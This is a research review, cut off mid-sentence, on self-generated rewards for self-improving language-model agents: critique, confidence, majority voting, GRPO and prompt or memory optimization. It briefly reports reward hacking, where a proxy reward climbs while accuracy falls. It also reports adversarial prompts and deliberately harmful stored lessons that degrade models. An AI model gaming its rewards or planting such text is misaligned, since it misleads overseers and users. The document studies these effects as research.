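# Reward signals for self-improving agents: textual critique, model confidence and majority voting

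## What a self-generated reward is and how it changes an agent

A self-generated reward is feedback that an AI system produces about its own work, without human labels or known answers to check against, and that then drives a change in the system. It can be a written critique, a measure of the model's confidence, or a count of how often its repeated answers agree. It is part of a wider field of research on self-improving AI, which has grown very fast. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) searched the literature for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found fewer than ten papers a quarter in early 2024 and roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the detailed training experiments use open models of about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

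### Agents, policies and rewards

Chen and colleagues define an agent as a language-model system that repeatedly observes something (the output of a tool, a file, an error message) and chooses an action until it meets a stopping condition. This definition excludes a model called once for one answer, though most of the training experiments use that simpler setting.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function from an observation to a probability distribution over the next action. When a model answers a mathematics question, the whole response can count as the action, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response or attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. Two rollouts on the same prompt usually differ, and the training method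 described below depends on these differences.

A reward is a score for a rollout. A verifiable reward comes from checking the result against a known answer, a software test or a formal rule. For example, if the known answer is 42, the reward is 1 for a final answer of 42 and 0 otherwise. A proxy reward stands in during training for what people actually want. Confidence and agreement are both proxies. Training rewards a model's agreement with itself in the hope that agreement correlates with correctness.

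Self-generated rewards are a proxy for use when verifiable rewards are hard to obtain. Verifiable rewards work well where they exist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily check correctness, and cautions that harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much. But verifiable rewards usually require somebody to supply the answers, and hard questions take a lot of work to write. According to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing a few hundred problems for FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A training run can use far more than that, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used around 144,000 questions for the reinforcement learning of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and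 colleagues, 2026) adds that the shortage is worse in specialized fields, where few people have the expertise to write a reference answer.

Having people judge the model's work directly does not solve the problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that human evaluation costs more as chains of reasoning grow longer, and that on problems near expert difficulty the evaluators may need a model's help to spot errors. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, expect obtaining reliable labels to become increasingly infeasible as models reach or pass human experts in specialized domains. A proof checker or compiler avoids this problem because it needs no stored answer, but much useful work has no such checker.

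### Two places where feedback can act

An agent consists of a model and the scaffold, or harness, around it. The scaffold is the prompt, the stored memory, the tools and the code that runs the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent as a pair $(\theta, \Sigma)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold. Feedback can change either the weights or the scaffold.

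Changing the scaffold mostly means editing text. Suppose an agent fails to book a flight because it misread a date format. It can write itself a note about the format, which becomes part of the model's input on the next task and changes the agent's behaviour without changing the weights. The agent can also store a skill, which is a named routine it can reuse, such as a tool or a written workflow. These edits take effect at once, a person can read them, and deleting the note undoes the change. But a false note in memory misleads the agent on every later task that retrieves it, and a carefully worded prompt can stop working when the task shifts slightly.

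Changing the weights is slower and takes much more computation than giving the model a written note. The advantage is that the lesson no longer depends on the note reaching the model at the right moment, but the update can alter behaviour on unrelated tasks and erase older abilities. People also can't read a weight update as they can a prompt, and undoing one requires restoring a saved copy of the model.

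According to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a model that criticizes its draft and writes a better one has improved the draft, but the agent itself has improved only if something reusable in the model or the harness is different afterwards.

### How GRPO turns rewards into weight updates

Many of the weight-updating experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The standard method before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO drops that network and compares several rollouts on the same prompt with one another. One round goes as follows:

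1. Sample a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy for one prompt.
2. Give each rollout a reward $r_i$.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout lies above or below its group's average. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

4. Adjust the weights so that the tokens of rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those of rollouts with negative advantages less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value in one update.

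If eight rollouts have rewards 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is also 0.5 if one divides by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Each rewarded rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and each unrewarded one has (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. When the reward covers only the final result, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning reinforces the bad reasoning too.

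If seven rollouts in the group instead earn 1 and one earns 0, the mean rises to 0.875 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.33. Each of the seven then gets an advantage of about +0.38, and the lone exception gets about −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update on the exception much stronger. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of GRPO's biases, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the rollouts agree. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains, so the exception's advantage would be −0.875. The extra weight is a minor technical problem when rewards come from a correct answer key. It matters more when the reward is agreement with the majority, because the exception may be the only correct rollout in the group.

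If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of a GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems, and found groups with no variation in reward at 58.77% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. The same thing happens with majority voting when a group is unanimous. Confidence scores are continuous and almost never tie exactly, so dividing by the standard deviation can turn even a trivial difference in confidence into advantages of ordinary size.

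Training usually includes a brake as well. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the full aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

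The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which equals zero when the policy matches the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how much a given departure costs. He and colleagues use the known exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is thus the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. If $\beta$ is 1, a response with reward 1 gains a factor of about 2.7 over a response with reward 0. *DeepSeekMath* set its KL coefficient to 0.04, and with a plain 0-or-1 reward that value makes the factor $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. A penalty of that size would barely restrain a policy that reached the optimum. Real runs take small steps and stop well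 short of it, so the length of training matters as well as $\beta$. Some training recipes leave the penalty out altogether, among them *AgentMath* (2025), which omits it to encourage exploration.

With 64 rollouts per question, GRPO raised the *DeepSeekMath* model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The rewards came from a separately trained scoring model, but the arithmetic above is the same for any source of reward, including a number that the policy computes about itself.

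### Three signals a model can produce about its own work

A critique is a written assessment that says what is wrong with an output and how to change it. It carries more information than a single number, and an agent can put it directly into its prompt or memory. To update weights with it, the training procedure must first convert the text into a training signal, such as a score or a preference for the revised answer over the original. Both uses assume that the critic can find the fault, but Ren and colleagues warn that a model can write a plausible critique that is mistaken.

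Confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigns while it writes. One measure, self-certainty, is the average divergence of its next-token distributions from a uniform distribution. Another uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is low when the model strongly favours one option. Rewarding high self-certainty or low entropy assumes that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Because GRPO compares rollouts on the same prompt, this must be true among answers to the same question. It is not enough for the model to be more confident on easy questions than on hard ones.

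Agreement-based methods sample several rollouts and reward those whose final answer matches the majority vote, meaning the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Training treats this answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct. In Yang and colleagues' software, a voting method writes the pseudo-label into the field that normally holds the reference answer, and the usual checker then runs unchanged. The assumption is that agreement tracks correctness, which fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical answers much better than essays.

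Surveys of self-improving agents sort feedback into similar categories but disagree about where voting belongs. Gao and colleagues distinguish textual feedback, internal rewards such as confidence, external rewards, and implicit rewards, which are signals a model can learn from without anyone labelling them as rewards. They put majority voting under external rewards, alongside test results and explicit rules, although their table of methods lists the voting methods they cite as internal. Ren and colleagues group voting, entropy and self-certainty as "consistency feedback", separate from critique and from scoring against a written rubric. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) also groups confidence and voting together, and He and colleagues class both as intrinsic. Liu and colleagues classify feedback by its source, which can be people, the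 environment, an AI judge, or a feedback mechanism that itself changes over time.

Majority voting is better described as an intrinsic signal, because every vote comes from the same policy. More samples give a more precise estimate of which answer the policy favours, but they add no outside information. Chen and colleagues rank signals by reliability, with formal proof checkers at the top, then tests and other execution results, then learned judges, and finally a model's own confidence and self-consistency. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal ranks higher, but they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

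### Terms for reading the results

A base model has only had pretraining on large amounts of text, while an instruction-tuned model has also had training to follow instructions. The two can respond very differently to the same reward, so an experiment's results can depend on which one it started from.

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 0.2 and a pass@8 of about 0.83. Sharpening is training that moves probability toward responses the model already preferred, and it can raise pass@1 without making any new problem solvable. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

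Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, and it can happen without a self-generated reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on program-checked rewards, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma and colleagues saw the same divergence when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open base model, on mathematics problems with majority voting as the reward. Such a run can end in collapse, where the proxy reward is still high, accuracy is falling and the outputs are no longer varied.

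## Critique that rewrites an agent's prompt, memory or skills

The simplest way to use a critique is to change the text an agent reads and leave its weights alone. Most methods of this kind follow some version of the same loop:

1. Run the agent on one or more tasks.
2. Record the trace, meaning the full text of the run: prompts, reasoning, tool calls and their results.
3. Have a model read the trace and diagnose what went wrong.
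4. Have a model rewrite a prompt, a memory entry or a skill to fix it.
5. Run the agent with the new text and measure whether it does better.
6. Keep the change or discard it.

The critique enters at steps 3 and 4. Steps 5 and 6 need a way to tell a better agent from a worse one, usually labelled answers. Some methods also give the critic information from the answer key at step 3. A method can therefore learn from "language feedback" and still depend on labels.

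### Self-Refine, Reflexion and TextGrad

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no answer key. It prompts a single model to write a draft, criticize it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. For example, given a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the model might write that a formula would be faster, then use the formula in its next draft. With GPT-4, the refined dialogue responses won 74.6% of comparisons against the first drafts. On math word problems, the solve rate rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, which Madaan and colleagues attributed to the model's failure to notice its errors. Self-Refine leaves out steps 5 and 6, and nothing carries over to the next task.

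*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent a memory of its reflections on past attempts. An evaluator scores each attempt, the model writes a short reflection on why it failed, and the agent reads its latest reflections (usually one to three) when it tries the same task again. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compares the agent's answer with the known one. The agent never sees the correct answer, but it does find out that it was wrong and gets another try, which a deployed agent usually can't count on. For ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, a simple rule told the agent to reflect if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. It completed 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated trials. For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests. The benefit of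 reflection wasn't only from getting another try, since on HotpotQA it improved the score by 8 percentage points more than showing the agent its previous attempt did.

*TextGrad* (2024) extended the idea to systems with several components. It borrows from backpropagation, which trains neural networks by working backwards from the final error to find how each weight contributed. TextGrad starts from an evaluation of the final output and works back through the components. At each one, a model writes how that component should change, given the criticism collected from later components. This written advice is the "textual gradient", and another model call uses it to edit the prompt. Depending on the setup, the first evaluation may contain the labelled correct answer or only a model's opinion.

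The method has no built-in check that the advice is sound. *TextualVerifier* (2025) added one that needs no labels. It generates variants of the reasoning steps and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and took about six model calls.

### GEPA and its comparison with GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared this kind of loop directly with GRPO. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, evolves the prompts of a system that may contain several modules, each a model call with its own prompt. It splits the labelled training data into a feedback set, which supplies material for critiques, and a selection set, which scores the candidates. Each round then goes as follows:

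1. Pick an existing version of the system and run it on three tasks from the feedback set.
2. Collect a score and written feedback for each run.
3. Choose one module (they take turns) and show a model its current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback. The model writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks, and discard it if the average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

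When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the selection set.

The "Pareto" part is the rule for picking a version in step 1. GEPA keeps any version that has the best score on at least one task in the selection set, unless another version makes it redundant. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how many tasks each one leads. If prompt A is best on five tasks and prompt B on one, B stays in the pool and gets picked about a sixth of the time. A search that always picks the highest scorer tends to get stuck, because it uses its whole budget on small variations of one idea. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the top scorer.

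GEPA uses labels to compute the scores that determine which prompts it keeps, and often to inform the written feedback as well. On HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, it lists the constraints the response broke.

The GRPO runs used groups of 12 rollouts and 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

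| Benchmark | Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Questions across several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | Finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Delegating queries without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
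| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO is about 6 points, and most of it comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two benchmarks where GEPA's written feedback names the missing documents. GRPO received only a number, so the two methods differed in how much information they received as well as in how they learned. On mathematics, where the feedback has less to add, the two methods were nearly level on LiveBench-Math, and GRPO won on AIME by nine answers out of 150 (30 problems, each run five times).

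The claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidate prompts on the selection set. It needed between 79 and 737 critique-producing rollouts to reach its best result, depending on the benchmark. The GRPO runs in the table trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, but a run that trained all the weights on a version of HoVer showed a similar gap.

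GEPA also works on models whose weights are not available. It raised the average of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.2%. TextGrad, given the same scores and similar feedback, reached 59.1%. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0%.

### ACE and the problem of rewriting everything

A model that rewrites an agent's whole memory after every task can lose most of that memory in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps such as email. The agent used an earlier method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps a running set of notes. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the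 agent scored without notes.

Their method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by splitting the work into three roles. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the trace, and a Curator turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code then adds the entries to a list and merges near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often the Generator marked it as helpful or harmful. On AppWorld's standard test tasks, the plain agent averaged 53.3% and ACE averaged 70.3%. Most of that gain disappeared without the incremental updates, when ACE averaged 56.9%.

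ACE skips GEPA's test of each candidate on held-out tasks and puts new entries straight into use, with the counters and merging as the main safeguards. This saves tokens, and on AppWorld ACE used about 81% fewer input tokens than GEPA while learning. But the quality of the memory then depends heavily on the information available to the Reflector.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, ACE raised the average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4% with labels and to 57.2% without them. The unlabelled version still received evidence from outside the model, because its code either ran or failed. FiNER, a test of tagging items in financial filings, has no such signal, and there ACE raised the score from 70.7% to 78.3% with labels but only to 71.1% without them. Access to labels mattered far more on this task than the strength of the Reflector model. When labels were available,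 replacing the Reflector with a weaker or stronger model kept the score between 76.6% and 78.5%.

The best length for the text is unsettled. Zhang and colleagues argue for long, detailed notes, while GEPA's prompts are fairly short. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) evolves the procedure for building the notes as well as the notes themselves. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and it reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

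### Finding which step to blame

A HotpotQA agent might search for documents, summarize them, write a second search query, search again and then answer. If the answer is wrong, any of these steps could be at fault, and rewriting the prompt for the final answer won't help if the second query was too vague. GEPA takes the modules in turn and uses a model to work out from the trace what each one did wrong. *NLPG* (Natural-Language Policy Gradients; Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) assigns blame more explicitly.

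NLPG leaves the model and the program fixed and stores short instructions for each module or type of task. After a failed run, it starts from the evaluation of the final answer and works backwards through the record of which modules passed output to which. At each module, a critic model reads the input, the output and any feedback from later modules. The critic can write a local correction and pass feedback to earlier modules. Each correction includes the module, a diagnosis of the failure, the proposed instruction, and the critic's confidence that the instruction will be useful again.

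In one example, the module used the broad word "musician" in the second query. After receiving a correction to be specific, it used "guitarist" instead, and the agent answered correctly. The agent had found all the supporting documents in both runs, so the correct answer did not come from extra evidence.

A single failure may be a fluke, so NLPG groups matching corrections from different runs and gives each group a score:

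$$w = \frac{\text{runs supporting the correction}}{\text{evaluated runs for that module}} \times \alpha \times \kappa$$

Here $\alpha$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\kappa$ is the critic's confidence. The full formula also has a safeguard for modules with few recorded runs. If 6 of 40 runs support a correction and the critic's confidence is 0.8, the score is 6/40 × 0.8 = 0.12. Only the three or four highest-ranked instructions go into a module's prompt. Since $\alpha$ is 1 for every failed run, the ranking depends on how often a correction recurs and how confident the critic is. A critic that makes the same confident mistake on many runs would give a bad instruction a high score.

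The main protection against this is a test on separate labelled tasks, and NLPG keeps the old instructions if the new set does not do well enough. The evaluator also uses the correct answers earlier, to describe failures to the critic, such as which constraints a response broke. The critic does not see the answers themselves.

With Qwen3-8B, NLPG averaged 59.0% on HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer, against 51.1% for GEPA and 39.3% for GRPO. The figures for the other methods are identical to those that Agrawal and colleagues published. Their IFBench test had 294 items and NLPG's had 150, so the IFBench scores may not be comparable. The evidence that attributing errors to modules helps is also weak, since removing that part of the method lowered the IFBench score by 3.3 points, or five answers out of 150. Removing the written corrections lowered it by 5.3 points, or eight answers.

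### Does written feedback behave like a gradient?

NLPG and TextGrad both use terms from calculus. A real gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter to reduce the error, and the chain rule carries that information back through every step. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether written feedback works similarly. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks, GPQA Diamond (expert-level science questions), Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth) and Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with invented operators). In most experiments they ran the loop for ten rounds, with three problems in each. They compared "naive" runs, which accept every new prompt, with "validated" runs, which generate several prompts and keep the best one only if it beats the current prompt.

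| What they changed | What a true gradient would predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the backward chain of critiques with one request to rewrite the prompt | Worse results | Significantly worse only on Web of Lies, in naive runs |
| Put wrong answers in the feedback as if they were correct | Much worse results | No significant drop on any task |
| Left the correct answers out of the feedback | Worse results | Significantly worse only on Web of Lies, in naive runs |
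| Asked a model to improve the prompt without showing it any tasks | No reliable gain | Gains on GPQA and arithmetic, though feedback did better on arithmetic and Web of Lies |
| Trained for 100 rounds on the same 30 problems | Training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy stalls or falls | Training accuracy was about the same after ten passes as after one |
| Trained for 100 rounds on consistently wrong answers | The agent learns the wrong answers | It did not learn them |

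The result with wrong answers weakens the analogy most. A network trained on false labels learns those false labels, but prompts optimized with wrong answers improved about as much as prompts optimized with correct ones. Melcer and colleagues favour the explanation that the feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short. A model can write that advice whether or not the answers it sees are right.

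These experiments cover only one model, and the validated configurations had five trials each, too few to detect even a large effect reliably. The naive configurations had 30, so their null results are stronger evidence. The tasks also gave the critic little to work with beyond the right answer. Feedback that names a missing document or a broken constraint could contain more task-specific information, and these experiments don't rule that out.

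In a follow-up experiment on Web of Lies, generating five candidate prompts per round and keeping the best one worked better than the naive method, but generating and testing a single candidate did not. When validation helps, the benefit seems to come from having more chances to find a good prompt rather than from blocking bad ones. Some of GEPA's gain may have the same source, since changing only its rule for picking candidates doubled the improvement.

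### When the stored lesson is wrong

A mistaken lesson can survive testing if it happens to raise the score. Melcer and colleagues traced one such case on Web of Lies, where the right answer to some puzzles is "unknown" because they have no definite solution. In this run, a critic model judged the answers, and labels served only to improve the critic and to choose among prompts. The critic wrongly judged all three characters in one puzzle to be truthful, when the status of one could not be determined. The next model in the chain concluded that the puzzles always have definite answers, and an emphatic instruction saying so ended up in the prompt.

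The instruction is false, but it raised accuracy because the model answered "unknown" too often, and that answer was wrong on most puzzles. Critiques based on the true answers produced milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before giving up, but the model often followed it only in part. Labelled testing therefore selects instructions that score well on the test tasks, whether or not the instructions are true. The same instruction would lower accuracy on a set of puzzles where "unknown" was correct more often.

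Without labels or another reliable signal, an agent that stores lessons can perform worse than one with no memory. Zhang and colleagues tested this on FiNER with agents that update their notes after each question, so an early mistake can affect every later answer. ACE lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%, and Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 68.3%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 55.8%, but ACE raised it to 70.5%. The damage therefore depends on the method and the model.

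In another experiment, ACE's Reflector was told to write harmful lessons at fixed intervals. Harmful lessons at every step brought FiNER accuracy down to 66.7%, 4 points below the model with no notes. At every fifth step, accuracy was 76.1%, only about 2 points below the 78.3% ACE achieved without the harmful lessons. This suggests that ACE can tolerate occasional errors, but the 78.3% was achieved with labels. The experiment does not show how well ACE would recover if the other lessons came from unlabelled guesses.

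Reading the stored text does not always reveal the problem. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered the score while still describing the task correctly. One resulting prompt added a few harmless facts, such as that honey never spoils, to an ordinary answer-formatting instruction. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from that instruction instead of an answer.

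Stored skills carry the same risk. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Live More Than Once*, compared several ways of building a skill library with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of them, AWM, saves workflows from successful runs, though a workflow that succeeded once may not help again. AWM raised the success rate on a tool-use benchmark from 58.0% to 64.7%. On MineDojo, a set of long Minecraft tasks, the success rate was 68.9% without skills and 56.7% with AWM, but the runs varied enough that the drop could be chance.

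HiSME writes tests for each skill and releases a revised skill only if it passes them. A model also reads later traces and judges whether each skill helped or harmed the task, and the system disables a skill that gets enough harmful verdicts and too few helpful ones. Without this filter, success on the tool-use benchmark fell from 78.0% to 73.5%, a difference of about two tasks out of 50. Because the verdicts come from a model, a skill that fails in ways the model does not recognize can stay in the library.

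## Critique used to update a model's weights

A training procedure can turn a written critique into a revised answer for the model to imitate, an extra rollout for GRPO, a reward for particular phrases, or a target for the model's next-token probabilities. Each method is meant to make the model answer well on its first attempt, without a critique in its prompt. By contrast, a prompt from GEPA or a reflection from Reflexion helps only while it is in the model's input.

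In most of the experiments below, the critic is a larger model or has information from an answer key or a test. These experiments show how well a model can learn from such critique, but not how well it can learn from critique it writes itself without that help.

### Training on revised answers

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, starts from prompts designed to provoke harmful answers:

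1. The model answers the prompt.
2. The same model criticizes the answer against a principle from a written list, the "constitution".
3. It rewrites the answer to fix the problem. Steps 2 and 3 can repeat with other principles.
4. Ordinary supervised training teaches a model to produce the revised answers directly.

Step 4 does not use the critique, so the critique affects the weights only through the revision. In a second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to the principles, and those choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but did not label which answers were harmful.

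Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method from Meta, had a model grade its own answers. The model wrote several answers to each prompt and gave each a score out of five with a short justification. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. The Meta team started with Llama 2 70B, an open model, and repeated the process in rounds. Each round's model was the judge in the next, so a bias toward its own outputs could carry over.

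*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) covers creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. One copy of Qwen3-8B writes a draft, another copy criticizes it, and the first copy revises it. A judge then compares the draft and the revision without reading the critique. If the judge prefers the revision, the pair goes into direct preference optimization (DPO) training.

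Revising a draft may improve it even without feedback. To check this, Kim and colleagues held the first drafts fixed and varied only the feedback. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the first drafts scored 72.33 out of 100. Revising without a critique added 0.97 points, revising with a critique of some other response added 0.55, and revising with a critique of the draft itself added 2.78. About a third of that 2.78-point gain therefore needed no critique, and the rest depended on feedback specific to the draft.

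### Critique-GRPO: learning from first attempts and revisions

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, because every advantage is zero. Critique-GRPO, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, introduced, uses critique to get a correct answer into such groups:

1. Sample a group of answers to a question.
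2. Give each answer a reward of 1 or 0 and a critique. These come either from a rule that compares the answer with the known one or from a critic model.
3. If every answer is wrong, have the policy revise each one with the critique in its prompt.
4. Add a few of the revisions to the group, choosing correct ones first.
5. Subtract the enlarged group's average reward from each reward to get the advantages, and update the weights.

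If four first attempts fail and one revision succeeds, the average reward is 0.2, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2.

The update trains the policy to produce the revision from the question alone. Some of its tokens may be very improbable without the critique, and a normal update would barely move them. Critique-GRPO therefore replaces a token's probability $p$ in the objective with

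$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 increases $f$ by about 0.076, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 increases $f$ by only 0.001. The update thus concentrates on the steps that the model would not have taken unaided. Critique-GRPO also omits the KL penalty, which would hold the policy back from these unfamiliar answers.

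The benefit depends heavily on the kind of critique. Zhang and colleagues took models that had already finished GRPO training and collected the training problems they failed in all four attempts. They then gave the models one of three critiques and asked for a revision. The last three columns show the percentage of these problems for which at least one revision was correct:

| Model after GRPO | Problems failed in all four attempts | "The solution is incorrect" | The same, plus the correct answer | Step-by-step critique |
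|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

During rule-based training, the bare verdict comes from checking the solution against the answer key, and the middle type of critique adds the key's answer. GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones in training, wrote the step-by-step critiques. The published example goes through the faulty solution line by line, outlines the correct method and ends with the correct answer, 7/25. Regardless of how GPT-4o got that answer, the critique contained much of the solution as well as the diagnosis, so some of the gain comes from teaching by a stronger model. The answer itself seems to have contributed little, since adding it to the verdict made almost no difference, which is surprising because a model could have copied it.

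The differences shrink once the critiques are used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained on 4,000 mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GRPO reached 41.2%, Critique-GRPO with bare verdicts 44.6%, and Critique-GRPO with step-by-step critiques 47.1%. An ablation added the changes one at a time to break down the 5.9-point gain over GRPO. Changes to the GRPO objective, including dropping the KL penalty, gave 1.5 points, adding a revision chosen at random gave 0.6, and choosing better revisions gave 0.7. The function $f$, which controls how strongly the update weights the revisions, gave 3.1 points, more than half of the gain.

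Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when trained with its own critiques of its answers, compared with 68.3% with GPT-4o's critiques and 63.8% with GRPO. This is the best evidence here that a model can use its own critiques in training, though the problems had known answers.

When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' conclusions, the policy's entropy rose sharply and its accuracy fell. In experiments by Melcer and colleagues, prompt optimization was much less sensitive to wrong answers. The two results are not quite comparable, because a critique's conclusion in Critique-GRPO can also set the numerical reward.

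### Text2Grad: giving each phrase a reward

Critique-GRPO still gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses the critique to work out which parts of the answer deserve credit or blame. GPT-4o first reasons through sample answers, writes a critique of each and lists the phrases that the critique identifies as good or poor. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, then learns to produce the same output and becomes the reward model.

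During training, the policy writes an answer and the reward model returns a critique with its two lists of phrases. Each token in a good phrase gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and the rest get 0. For a summary of a Reddit post, the good phrases might include "200 page unpublished novel" and the poor ones "finding a good editor". The core of the update is

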